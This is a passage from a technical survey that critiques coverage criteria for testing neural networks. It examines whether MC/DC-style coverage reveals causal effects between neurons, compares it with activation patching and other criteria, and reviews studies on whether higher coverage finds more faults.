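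Their method uses the network's internal structure to choose which inputs to label, so that the outputs of the last hidden layer are distributed in the sample much as they are in all the unlabelled data. It needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling for the same precision. With 180 labelled ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation of the accuracy estimate was a little over 2 per cent. The critics therefore do treat a network's neurons as informative, but they use them to find a representative sample rather than to list cells to fill, as a coverage criterion does.

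But they go too far when they say that the usual reasons for looking for rare bugs, including the needs of highly reliable systems, don't apply to neural networks. If a pedestrian detector fails on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 180 inputs has less than a 2 per cent chance of including a failure. Even if the sample gives an accurate estimate of average performance, testers still have to search for the rare failures, and structural coverage may or may not help them do that.

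Another reply is that the criteria do not depend on how the tester decides whether a test has passed. Sun and colleagues say this explicitly, and a tester could measure SS coverage on natural inputs and have people label them.

This is correct, so the critique of the reported error counts doesn't by itself show that the criteria are worthless. In practice, though, the choice of criterion limits the choice of pass rule. Sun and colleagues reached at most about 30 per cent SS coverage with natural digits, so a tester who wants more has to construct inputs. Because there are thousands of pairs to cover, the practical way to judge those inputs is to compare each with the labelled image it came from, which tests only local robustness.

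The last reply is that the difficulty comes from using single neurons as features, which Sun and colleagues call the hardest case for generating tests. In their VGG16 experiment, larger features were associated with larger changes to the images, so using larger features weakens the link between coverage and tiny perturbations.

Larger features do not necessarily make natural pairs easier to find. Under the same simple model, a feature of k neurons has a probability of 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ of changing sign alone. Each neuron added to the feature divides this probability by nine, because that neuron must now change sign instead of keeping it. Larger features help only if their neurons tend to switch together, or if the tester chooses them after seeing which neurons switched. In a layer of 500 neurons, exactly 50 will switch for about 6 per cent of natural pairs, and a tester could call those 50 a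 feature. But such a layer has more than 10⁶⁹ sets of 50 neurons, so a criterion that accepted any of them would have too large a total to measure coverage against.

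## Whether a covered pair shows a causal effect

The main claimed advantage of the MC/DC-style criteria over neuron coverage is that a covered pair shows one feature affecting another. In 2018 Sun and colleagues introduced the four criteria as ways to cover "causal changes". The 2019 version uses "state changes" in that passage, but elsewhere still calls them the first criteria to capture causal relationships in a network. Sun and colleagues also write that SS coverage "provides evidence" that a condition's change of sign "independently affects" the sign of the decision. This wording comes from MC/DC, where it is justified, but whether it is justified for a network depends on what stays fixed between the two tests.

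### Fixed signs and fixed values

| | Unique-cause MC/DC | SS coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A true-or-false test that a programmer wrote | A set of neurons in one layer that the tester chose |
| Decision | The Boolean expression built from the conditions | A set of neurons in the next layer |
| Change in the condition | True becomes false, or false becomes true | Every neuron in the set changes sign |
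| Held fixed | The truth value of every other condition | The sign of every other neuron in the layer |
| Free to vary | The variables behind the other conditions | The output of every other neuron that stays on |
| Change in the decision | The outcome flips | Every neuron in the set changes sign |

In code, the variable b can be 5 in one test and 900 in the other, as long as "b = 0" is false both times. The decision receives only the condition's truth value, so this change in b can't affect the outcome through that condition. If all conditions but one keep their truth values and the outcome flips, the condition that changed must have caused the flip.

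A neuron that stays off outputs zero in both tests, but a neuron that stays on passes its value to the next layer, and that value can go from 0.2 to 200 without changing sign. In LeNet-5, an average image turns on 31 per cent of the neurons. At that rate, about 155 neurons in a layer of 500 could change their outputs between two tests that are supposed to isolate one neuron.

Take a decision neuron with two conditions, each of which passes through a ReLU first:

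d = 0.01 c1 + c2 − 1

| | c1 | c2 | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Test 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.005 |
| Test 1 with only c1 changed | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.795 |
| Test 1 with only c2 changed | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Between tests 1 and 2, c1 changes sign, c2 keeps its sign and d changes sign, so the two tests SS-cover the pair (c1, d). But switching on c1 alone barely changes d, while raising c2 alone changes d's sign. The tests don't cover the pair (c2, d) under any of the four criteria. SS and SV coverage require c2 to change sign, and VS and VV coverage exclude these tests because c1 changes sign.

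The tests would cover (c1, d) even if the weight of c1 were zero, since d would still go from −0.8 to 1. Sun and colleagues would exclude that case because they count only connected features as conditions. But the definition of a covered pair doesn't include the weight, so weights of 0.01 and 10 count the same.

Masking MC/DC also lets other conditions change, but only where the logic of the expression guarantees that they had no influence on the outcome. SS coverage lets other neurons change without that guarantee. This difference is easy to overlook. For example, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, a study of coverage criteria on language models, summarise SS coverage as requiring all other neurons in the condition's layer to "remain unchanged".

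### The published examples

The same thing happens in the examples with which Sun and colleagues explain their criteria. Because a decision neuron's sum is a weighted sum of outputs, anyone can split a change in it exactly:

change in d = w₁ × (change in output of c1) + w₂ × (change in output of c2) + …

Their example of SS coverage uses the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) in the toy network. From the first input to the second, the output of c1 falls from 0.4 to 0, the output of c2 rises from 0 to 2, and c3 stays off. The weights from c1 and c2 to d1 are 2 and −7, so the change in c1 lowers d1 by 0.8 and the change in c2 lowers it by 14. Switching off c1 alone would leave d1 at exactly 0, which counts as on. Raising c2 alone would take d1 to −13.2. The change in c2 therefore turns d1 off, although the covered pair is (c1, d1).

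This example is less damaging than it looks because it depends on two values being exactly zero. If the zero at c2 didn't count as on, the tests would cover nothing. And d1 stays on without c1 only because its value is also exactly zero.

The nearby input (0.1, −0.01) avoids both ties, with c1 at 0.39, c2 at 0.02 and d1 at 0.64. Switching off c1 alone now flips d1, taking it to −0.14, and raising c2 alone to 2 flips it as well. In the other direction, starting from (0, −1), neither change alone switches d1 on, so it is hard to say that either neuron "independently" affects the decision here.

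The published example of SV coverage involves no ties, but its mistake is worse. Sun and colleagues cover the pair (c1, d2) with the inputs (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1), between which d2 falls from 12 to 2.1. But the weight from c1 to d2 is 3, so switching on c1 raised d2 by 0.9. d2 fell because the output of c2, which has a weight of 6, dropped from 2 to 0.2 and lowered d2 by 10.8. Without the change in c1, d2 would have fallen further, to 1.2.

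c1 does affect d1, and the inputs (0, −1) and (3, −1) demonstrate this properly. For both inputs, c2 outputs 2 and c3 is off, while d1 goes from −14 to 8 as c1 switches on. Both inputs belong to the suite of eight that SS-covers all nine pairs between the hidden layers.

That suite shows a causal effect for eight of the nine pairs. For four of them, it contains two tests between which the other condition neurons have the same outputs. For another four, those outputs differ, but changing the condition's output alone would still flip the decision, starting from either test. (One of these, (c3, d3), again relies on a tie.) The suite fails for (c2, d3). Between (2, 1) and (1, −1), d3 rises from −9 to 5, but the change in c2 alone would raise it only to −1. The rest of the rise comes from c1, whose output falls from 9 to 3.

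So SS coverage often finds real effects, at least in a network this small, but the coverage figure would be the same if it did not.

Interference is probably worse in large networks. In the toy network, only two other neurons can interfere with each condition. If 155 others stay on in a larger network, and each independently contributes about as much to the change as the condition does, the condition accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance in that change. Using two nearly identical images doesn't obviously help, because it shrinks the condition's contribution along with the others.

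The shape of the ReLU adds to this, because a neuron whose pre-activation value goes from −0.001 to 0.001 changes its output by only 0.001, whereas a Boolean condition always switches fully between false and true. The concolic search picks condition neurons close to zero and changes the input as little as possible, so it may produce many conditions that barely switch and pass almost no change on to the decision they supposedly flipped.

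### Changing one neuron directly

Replacing one neuron's output and leaving the rest alone, as in the calculations above, is a standard technique among researchers who study the inner workings of networks. They call it activation patching. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), lists the usual replacement values: zeros, averages over many inputs, random noise, or the activations from another input. The last of these is the closest to an independence pair. The researcher

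1. runs the network on a source input and stores the activation of interest,
2. runs it on a base input up to the same place,
3. discards the base activation there and inserts the stored one, and
4. lets the rest of the network run as usual.

*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) states that observing activations can reveal correlations, but establishing a causal link requires an intervention. SS coverage relies only on observation, since it compares two complete runs of the network and never changes one neuron by itself.

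A convenient score for a patch is the fraction of the total change that it reproduces:

share = (patched value − base value) / (source value − base value)

With the first input of each pair as the base, the scores are:

| Tests | Change in the decision neuron | Share of c1 | Share of c2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | d from −0.8 to 1.005 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Published SS example | d1 from 0.8 to −14 | 5% | 95% |
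| Published SV example | d2 from 12 to 2.1 | −9% | 109% |
| Nearest solution to (0, −1), from the linear program | d1 from −14 to 0 | 33% | 67% |
| (0, −1) and (3, −1) | d1 from −14 to 8 | 100% | 0% |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because a patch may overshoot or push in the wrong direction. In the SV example, c1 pushes in the wrong direction and c2 overshoots.

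Between adjacent layers, the patch takes one multiplication and one addition. A tester could therefore keep SS coverage but count a pair only if the condition's own change is enough to flip the decision. Coverage would fall and tests would be harder to find, but each covered pair would show a causal effect. To measure effects on later layers or on the network's output, the tester has to rerun the rest of the network for every patch, because the ReLUs in between may block a change or let it through.

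The main objection to patching is that no real input may ever put the network into the patched state. The toy network has two inputs and three neurons in its first hidden layer, so any two of their sums determine the third:

c3 = −c1/4 − 5c2/8

One of these sums cannot change while the other two stay fixed. The neurons' outputs are less constrained, because a neuron that is off outputs zero whatever its sum. The verdict on the SV example therefore still holds. The real input (0.325, −1) gives the same outputs as (0, −1) except at c1, and d2 is then 12.9. The real input (0, −0.1) gives the same outputs as (0, −1) except at c2, and d2 is then 1.2. For the SS example, the real input (0.35, −1) reproduces the patch on c2. But switching off c1 alone leaves all the outputs at zero, and only the input (0, 0) produces those outputs.

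Code has a similar problem. In the decision "(x > 1) or (x > 5)", no test can make the second condition true and the first false. MC/DC counts only combinations that some test produces, so the tester has to explain the missing coverage. Patching would supply the missing combination, but the program can never reach that state.

This problem occurs in practice in large networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found, across a wide range of methods, that interventions often push a network's activations away from those it produces naturally. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes the altered activations trigger parts of the network that natural inputs leave dormant. The result then seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network works, even though it is not evidence about the network's ordinary behaviour.

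Researchers have begun to check whether patched activations are unusual for the network. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) records the mean and covariance of each component's activations on ordinary inputs, then measures how far a patched activation lies from that mean, in units scaled to the normal spread. It flags any patch more than 2 units away. If a flagged patch also produces at least a tenth of the effect under study, the library labels it suspect. When more than 30 per cent of the components are suspect, it marks the whole result as unreliable.

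Such checks can also support an intervention. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines how Google's language model Gemma 3 arrives at the confidence it states in an answer. It compared the activation shifts caused by three kinds of intervention with the natural variation over 3,000 trials, and reports that the shifts stayed within that variation. They were about as large at the text position where intervening affected stated confidence as at the next position, where the effect was markedly different. This is a good argument against general disruption as the explanation. It is weaker evidence that the patched states could occur, because the measures were the activation vector's length and its direction relative to the original, and a vector can be ordinary in both respects even if no input produces it.

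Even a realistic patch is only one piece of evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls for a pattern in which inserting the activations restores a behaviour, removing them destroys it, and the effect holds on examples that weren't used to find it. A patch also shows only what one neuron does to another, so it can't replace a test. Coverage is supposed to describe what the test suite has exercised, and a state that the researcher inserted by hand is not part of the suite.

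### Recovering the network's connections

Ji, Ma and Yuan (2023), in *CC*, propose a criterion that infers causal links from the whole test suite instead of from two tests at a time. They argue that existing criteria do not represent how one neuron influences later ones. Ren and colleagues explain in detail how their "causal coverage" works.

The network itself serves as a causal graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each connection between adjacent layers. The tester runs the suite, records the neurons' outputs and tries to recover the edges from these records alone. If E is the set of real edges and Ê the set of recovered ones, then

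CC = |E ∩ Ê| / |E|

Scientists usually apply causal discovery methods to data, such as medical data, to try to infer a graph they don't know. Here the graph is already known, and the question is whether the tests vary enough for the methods to recover it.

In principle, an edge between two neurons exists if they remain statistically dependent no matter which other neurons one controls for. Checking every set of other neurons would take too long, so the method uses a shortcut. For an edge from x to y, let v₁ to vₖ be the confounding neurons, which also feed y and may vary with x.

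1. Measure how strongly each confounder varies with x, and divide by the total: αᵢ = |cov(vᵢ, x)| / Σ |cov(vⱼ, x)|.
2. Shrink each confounder's output accordingly: vᵢ′ = (1 − αᵢ) vᵢ.
3. Recompute y from x and the shrunken outputs.
4. Test whether the recomputed y still depends on x. If it does, count the edge as recovered.

In the constructed example, c2 is the only confounder for c1, so its α is 1 and the method removes all of its effect from d. The remainder depends only on c1. This improves on SS coverage, which counted all of c2's effect as c1's.

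The correction gets weaker as the number of confounders grows, because the values of α always add up to 1. If three confounders have covariances with x in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, they keep 40, 70 and 90 per cent of their outputs. If x is in a layer of 500 neurons and the other 499 all vary with it equally, each of them keeps 99.8 per cent of its output, so the method removes almost none of the confounding. It works best when one or two neurons account for most of the overlap.

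The formula can also count false discoveries as coverage. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer has an edge to every neuron in the next, so any link the method infers between them is in E and counts, even if the dependence came entirely from confounders that the method failed to remove. Convolutional networks allow a better check because many neurons in adjacent layers are not connected, and a link inferred between two such neurons can be identified as false.

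A recovered edge also shows less than an independence pair, because it shows only that x makes some difference to y, whereas MC/DC requires a condition to change the outcome. Tests for dependence can also detect weaker links with more data, so coverage will probably rise as a suite grows, even if the new test cases are much like the old ones.

Computation also limits the method, which needs the covariance of every pair of neurons in a layer, or about 8 million values for 4,000 neurons. Ren and colleagues used three layers of each language model, citing earlier evidence that three are enough. Ji and colleagues tested causal coverage on natural images, adversarial examples and inputs that trigger backdoors, and report that it outperforms earlier criteria with a moderate amount of computation. Those comparisons concern how the criterion responds to unusual inputs, and a criterion can respond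 well to them without identifying causes correctly.

Few others have taken this approach. Guo and colleagues classify causal coverage as "connection-wise", a group that makes up 4.2 per cent of the criteria they sort for feedforward networks. They classify SS coverage as "path-wise", the largest group at 35.4 per cent.

### Contributions and critical neurons

A simpler remedy is to take the weights into account, as Guo and colleagues do in contribution coverage. This criterion multiplies a neuron's output by the weight of its connection to a neuron in the next layer, and counts the connection as covered if the product exceeds a threshold. On test 2 of the constructed example, c1 contributes 0.005 to d and c2 contributes 2, so with any sensible threshold only the connection from c2 would count as covered.

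This fixes that example but drops the comparison between tests. A connection can contribute a lot to a decision without being able to change it. In the published SS example, c2 contributes −14 to d1 on the input (0, −1). If another neuron had contributed +100, c2 would have made no difference to the sign of d1, but a threshold on size alone would count its connection as equally well exercised.

Berthier, Schewe and Huang (2023) also weight coverage by importance. They extract a few hidden features from the network's activations and weight them by their contribution to its output. They say this makes it possible to determine the causal relationship between neurons and behaviour. Huang also helped propose SS coverage, so this is a change of approach within the same group. But a feature's importance for the final output is not the same as its effect on the next feature, and showing that an important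 feature is a cause still requires intervention.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) did run such interventions in *NPC*. Their neuron path coverage traces the network's answer backwards using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the predicted label's score among the neurons of the previous layer according to their contributions, then repeats this for each earlier layer, so the relevance in every layer adds up to the same score. In each layer, Xie and colleagues select the neurons with the highest relevance until their total exceeds a chosen fraction of the score. These sets of neurons form the input's "critical decision path".

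To check that the paths matter, they set the outputs of all the neurons on a path to zero and counted how often the network's label changed. Then they did the reverse and set every neuron off the path to zero. With the fraction at 0.8, the results on the training data were:

| Network and data | Neurons on the path | Label changes, path set to zero | Label changes, all others set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
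| SADL-1, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 100% | 1.5% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 29.6% | 100% | 1.2% |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 51.9% | 99.8% | 13.9% |

The last column shows the more impressive result. On MNIST, the researchers could set the 87 per cent of neurons off the path to zero, and the network still gave the same label 98 times out of 100. This is partly due to how the path is defined. Only neurons that support the label can be on it, so the neurons set to zero include all those that count against the label, and removing them helps to preserve it. Setting so many neurons to zero may also produce states that no input would.

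Another of their experiments raises a problem for any method that changes one neuron at a time. They split each path into fifths by relevance and set one fifth to zero. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, removing the most relevant fifth changed 97.94 per cent of the labels. For SADL-2 it changed only 9.13 per cent, although removing the whole path changed all of them. The neurons in SADL-2 evidently compensate for one another. A tester who changed them one at a time might conclude that hardly any of them matters, much as changing A has no effect on "A or B" while B is true. In code, the tester can first set B to false, but with hundreds of neurons it is much less clear which others to switch off.

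The interventions support the choice of neurons, but the coverage figure then measures something else. Xie and colleagues group the paths of the training inputs into a few clusters for each class and merge each cluster into one typical path. For a new test, they calculate in each layer what fraction of the neurons on either path are on both. They divide the range of this similarity from 0 to 1 into 200 equal buckets, and coverage is the fraction of buckets that the suite reaches:

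SNPC = buckets reached / (classes × clusters per class × layers × buckets)

A second version, ANPC, uses the distance between the test's neuron outputs and those of a similar training input. For the MNIST network, with ten classes and four clusters each, SNPC has 8,000 buckets per layer. A test fills a new bucket when the similarity between its path and a typical path falls in a range that no earlier test has covered. High coverage therefore shows that the tests vary in the neurons that influence the network's answers, which may well be useful. It doesn't show that any neuron affected any other, because a "path" only lists the important neurons in each layer and doesn't record which of them influenced which neurons in the next.

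### Triplets of neurons

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, by Sekhon and Fleming, proposes a criterion that stays closer to MC/DC. It uses triplets of two neurons in one layer and one in the next, where each neuron is either on or off. The test suite must include all four on/off combinations for every two neurons in a triplet. Four tests can be enough for one triplet, since 000, 011, 101 and 110 (where 1 means on) contain every required combination.

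Sekhon and Fleming say that this captures both the independent effect of a condition neuron and its interaction with others in its layer. The claim about interaction is fair, but the claim about independent effects holds only in a weak sense. Full coverage of a triplet (c1, c2, d1) guarantees two tests in which c1 and d1 both change while c2 keeps its state. (Among the tests with c2 on, c1 and d1 must each take both states, so two of those tests must differ in both.) But every other neuron in the layer may change sign between those two tests, whereas SS coverage fixes the signs of all neurons in the layer except c1. A condition neuron with no connection to the decision neuron could therefore satisfy triplet coverage.

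A strong effect can make full coverage impossible. In the toy network, only c1 has a negative weight to d3, so d3 cannot be off unless c1 is on. Coverage requires an input for which both are off, but none exists, except arguably (0, 0), where every sum is zero. The triplets that contain c1 and d3 therefore remain incomplete, even though the effect of c1 on d3 is one of the clearest in the network. When the input changes from (0, −1) to (3, −1), the change in c1 alone takes d3 from 8 to −3.

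The number of triplets grows quickly as well. Two layers of 500 neurons have 250,000 neuron pairs between them, but more than 62 million triplets. LeNet-5 has 651,720 triplets, and Sekhon and Fleming needed about two seconds to update its coverage.

Their experiments used three LeNet networks for digit recognition. Ten random inputs gave an average triplet coverage of 8.9 per cent, compared with 30.5 per cent for neuron coverage. After 550 generated tests, triplet coverage was 31 per cent and neuron coverage was 98.5 per cent. Triplet coverage is harder to complete, but on LeNet-1 it reached only about 11.6 per cent because most tests switched every neuron on. This reflects how the network responds to inputs, so more testing of the same kind would not have changed the figure much.

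Of the 550 tests, 483 (87.8 per cent) made the networks disagree. Sekhon and Fleming contrast this with a maximum of 11 per cent for the MC/DC-style criteria on networks of similar size. The comparison is unfair because their search, like the one in *DeepXplore*, aimed directly at disagreements between networks, while Sun and colleagues counted a different kind of failure. To find out how many of the 483 disagreements were due to the criterion, one would have to run the same search with and without the triplets.

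## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Coverage could help people test a neural network in three ways. A test suite with higher coverage might reveal more faults than another of the same size. A search for new tests might find more faults if it tries to raise coverage. Retraining a network on those tests might make it more robust. None of these claims implies another, and the main studies test different ones. Most of the studies measured only neuron-level criteria, such as neuron coverage and boundary coverage, so they are at best indirect evidence about SS coverage.

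### Suites of the same size

Larger suites tend to have both higher coverage and more failing tests, so Chen and colleagues compared only suites of the same size. They used nine pairings of network and dataset: one classifier of handwritten digits, five classifiers of photographs, two networks that steer a car and one that recognises spoken words. For each pairing and attack method, they drew 500 suites of 1,000 inputs, each a random mix of natural and adversarial inputs. Suites of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results.

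They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how a test suite's coverage relates to its share of adversarial inputs. The correlation is 1 if suites with higher coverage always contain a larger share, −1 if they always contain a smaller one, and about 0 if there is no trend. Chen and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 weak.

The table gives some of their results, with the attack in brackets. C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that fools the network, while FGSM does not minimise the change. The last column shows surprise coverage, which divides the range of surprise adequacy (an input's distance from the training data) into 1,000 sections and counts how many the tests reach.

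| Network | Neuron | Top-3 | 1,000-section | Boundary | Strong activation | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits (FGSM) | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (FGSM) | −0.34 | 0.07 | −0.33 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (C&W) | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet (FGSM) | 0.34 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
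| Chauffeur, steering (black patches) | 0.27 | −0.98 | −0.99 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words (audio attack) | −0.79 | −0.96 | −0.51 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

1,000-section coverage had a positive correlation of at least 0.4 in only one of the 29 combinations of network and attack, and a significant negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best of the five structural criteria, with five correlations of at least 0.4 and three negative ones. Correlations with the share of inputs that the network got wrong were almost the same.

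Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the wide spread of adversarial inputs that Li and colleagues had found. That would explain correlations near 0, but not a correlation of −0.99, which means that coverage ranked the suites in almost exactly the reverse of the right order. For Chauffeur, the reason may be how the criteria are defined. If a patch pushes a neuron beyond its training range, the image counts towards boundary coverage but reaches none of that neuron's sections. A suite with more patched images may therefore cover more boundaries and fewer sections.

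The correlation also depends on the attack. On ResNet-20, the correlation for strong activation coverage is 0.72 with FGSM and only 0.14 with C&W. FGSM tends to change images more, which makes it easier to push neurons out of their usual range. The criterion may therefore reflect how much an image has changed more than whether the network misclassifies it.

With natural inputs alone, the correlations with the share of errors were even weaker. Of 61 correlations, including those for surprise coverage, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. Chen and colleagues point out that many of the networks make few errors on natural inputs, so the share of errors hardly differs between suites. It hardly differs for inaccurate networks either, because the suites are random samples. VGG-19 gets about 35 per cent of ImageNet photographs wrong, and the share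 in a random suite of 1,000 will usually be within three percentage points of that. Coverage therefore has very little variation to predict, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would distinguish a carefully built suite from a careless one.

Surprise coverage's correlations in the table were at least moderate for five of the nine pairings. But surprise coverage depends heavily on the highest surprise value the tester chooses to include, and there is no guidance on how to choose it. When Chen and colleagues left out roughly the top tenth of values, the correlation with FGSM fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. They still think measuring the distance from the training data is more promising than counting covered neurons, and suggest combining the two.

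They left SS coverage out of the main study because it takes too much computation. A suite of 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs of tests to compare, and the study took more than six months even without SS coverage. They ran one small experiment on it, using 200 suites of 1,000 images each, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and the C&W attack. The correlation between SS coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54.

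This is direct evidence that a suite with high SS coverage need not contain many adversarial examples. But it comes from one network and one attack, and the result may also depend on how the suites were mixed. Near-copies are the easiest way to cover single-neuron pairs, and a suite contains both an image and its adversarial copy only by chance. If 500 natural and 500 adversarial images are each drawn from 10,000, about 25 images will appear in both versions, while a suite of only one kind will have none. SS coverage might therefore rise and then fall as the share of adversarial images grows, and a single rank correlation would not capture that pattern well.

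Usman and colleagues also kept suite size fixed but saw the opposite tendency on a digit network. SS coverage rose when FGSM images replaced up to a tenth of the ordinary ones. Both experiments are small and their results disagree, so they don't establish much in either direction.

### Counting faults instead of failures

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, by Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues, compares test suites by the number of distinct faults they reveal, using only natural inputs. The researchers use a separate network to extract 512 features from each misclassified image, then add the image's correct label and the label it received. They cluster images with similar features and labels, and count each cluster as one fault. Across six pairings of network and dataset, this gave between 85 and 187 faults per network.

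To check that a group behaves like a fault, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two of the networks on the original training data plus 85 per cent of the images in one group. They then tested the remaining images in that group and the images in all the others, every one of which the original network had got wrong. They did this for the ten largest groups:

| Network | Correct after retraining, same group | Correct after retraining, other groups |
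|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The groups therefore reflect something about why the network fails, but they are not fully separate, because retraining on one group also corrected more than a quarter of the errors in the others.

The researchers then drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared the number of faults in each suite with its coverage. They used five neuron-level criteria and two forms of surprise coverage, but no MC/DC-style criterion. Most of the correlations were not significant, and those that were formed no clear pattern. On LeNet-1, the correlation for boundary coverage was −0.30 with suites of 100 images and 0.32 with suites of 200. Top-k coverage did better on the 12-layer network, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.36 at three of the five sizes.

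Their alternative, geometric diversity, measures how different the images in a suite are from one another. If V is a table with one row of features for each image in suite S, then

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

The score is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. With only two features per image, two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1. If the second image has features (0.9, 0.1), the score falls to 0.01 because the images are nearly the same. Any exact duplicate brings the score to zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. A suite with more images than features also scores zero, so the number of features limits the size of the suite.

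On the 12-layer network and three LeNet networks, the correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 at every suite size. This consistency is diversity's main advantage over coverage. These correlations would still count as weak on the scale that Chen and colleagues use. A rank correlation of 0.3 means diversity accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the suites' ranking.

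There is also a risk of circularity, because the same features measure diversity and define the faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this by grouping all the test images, including those the network got right. Suites that covered more of these groups did not contain more faults, which is some reassurance. But the result depends on how one counts faults, since neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with plain error rates in preliminary experiments. Counting distinct faults seems a better way to measure what a tester learns.

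A tester can calculate geometric diversity without running the network or seeing inside it, which makes it practical for choosing images to label from a large unlabelled collection. But the score would be the same if the network's weights were random, so it measures how varied the test suite is and can't show which inputs this network is likely to get wrong.

### Searching for tests that raise coverage

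The experiments so far rank suites that already exist. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, built coverage into the search itself. They modified two standard attacks, C&W and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps like FGSM's while staying within a set distance of the original image. Their version of C&W looks for the change δ to an image x that minimises

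c × L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + w × Σ D(layer outputs, uniform)

L is low when the network gives a wrong answer, and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. D measures how unevenly activity is spread over the neurons of a layer, and the sum runs over the layers the researchers target. A larger weight w pushes the search towards images that activate many neurons to a similar degree, which raises neuron coverage.

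They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images for eight networks: four for digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two for steering. The extra term raised neuron coverage as intended, by an average of 17 per cent of its original value at a threshold of 0.2. The attacks' average success rate fell as the term's weight, w, increased, from 65 per cent at a weight of zero to 53 per cent at 1 and 35 per cent at 100,000.

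Harel-Canada and colleagues then calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success, one for each network and attack at each of four thresholds. Only two were strongly positive (above 0.7), and 33 were negative. Even for a single network and attack, the correlation could change sign with the threshold. For the C&W attack on a ten-layer digit network, it was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at 0.2.

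Their results support the claim that raising neuron coverage is not a dependable way to find more failures, but not their stronger conclusion that higher coverage leads to fewer detected defects. Most of the correlations were weak, and their averages over the networks were close to zero in seven of the eight settings. On ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59, which is respectable but below the threshold of 0.7. The fall in attack success is also hard to interpret, because a search that has to satisfy an additional aim will usually do worse at its original one. A comparison with an added aim unrelated to coverage would show whether raising coverage does particular harm.

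The other two results are more damaging. Harel-Canada and colleagues used two measures for judging computer-generated pictures to estimate how natural the images looked. Of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, 44 were negative and only one was strongly positive. They also examined whether the network's answers remained evenly spread over the possible labels, as they were for the original images. Of the correlations between coverage and this evenness, 21 were negative and three were strongly positive.

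Variety can fall because some labels go with higher neuron coverage than others, so a search can raise coverage by pushing many images towards those labels. Pei and colleagues had found that images of different digits together activate more neurons than images of the same digit, but they were looking at natural images. A measure that tracks variety in ordinary data can stop doing so once a search is trying to increase it.

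Harel-Canada and colleagues measured only neuron coverage, so their result on naturalness may not apply to SS coverage. Their method spreads activity across a whole layer, whereas Sun and colleagues use linear programs to find the smallest change that covers a pair.

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided search tool, with PGD, an attack that ignores coverage. DeepHunter alters images, such as by blurring or rotating them, and uses coverage to decide which ones to pursue. Each method generated 1,000 images for each of eight networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or pictures of house numbers.

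PGD fooled seven of the networks with at least 99.8 per cent of its images, while DeepHunter's rate ranged from 61.7 to 94.4 per cent. DeepHunter did better only on VGG-16, where its rate was 94.4 per cent and PGD's was 88.7 per cent. DeepHunter's largest pixel changes were also 3 to 100 times as big as PGD's. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing pixel changes puts DeepHunter at a disadvantage, because rotating a picture slightly changes many pixels a great deal without changing what it shows.

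These figures don't isolate the effect of coverage, because they compare two complete tools and PGD also has the advantage of using the gradient. Isolating it would require running DeepHunter with its coverage feedback switched off. In a more informative experiment, the team altered a gradient attack to limit any change in coverage, and it still succeeded almost every time on all the networks. A search can evidently find plenty of failures without covering anything new, whereas finding a fault in a line of code that no test has run requires a test that runs it.

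### Retraining on the new tests

Finding a failure is only useful if someone can act on it. A programmer who finds a bug corrects the faulty code. The closest equivalent for a network is to add the failing inputs, with correct labels, to the training data and retrain.

Yan and colleagues retrained their networks in two ways, once with coverage-guided images from DeepHunter and once with PGD images. They then measured accuracy on ordinary images and on new images of both kinds. The table shows one network for each dataset, with the change from the original network in brackets, in percentage points:

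| Network | Retrained with | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, digits | Coverage-guided | 98.7% (+0.1) | 90.3% (+2.4) | 0% (0) |
| LeNet-1, digits | PGD | 97.6% (−1.1) | 91.3% (+3.4) | 19.2% (+19.2) |
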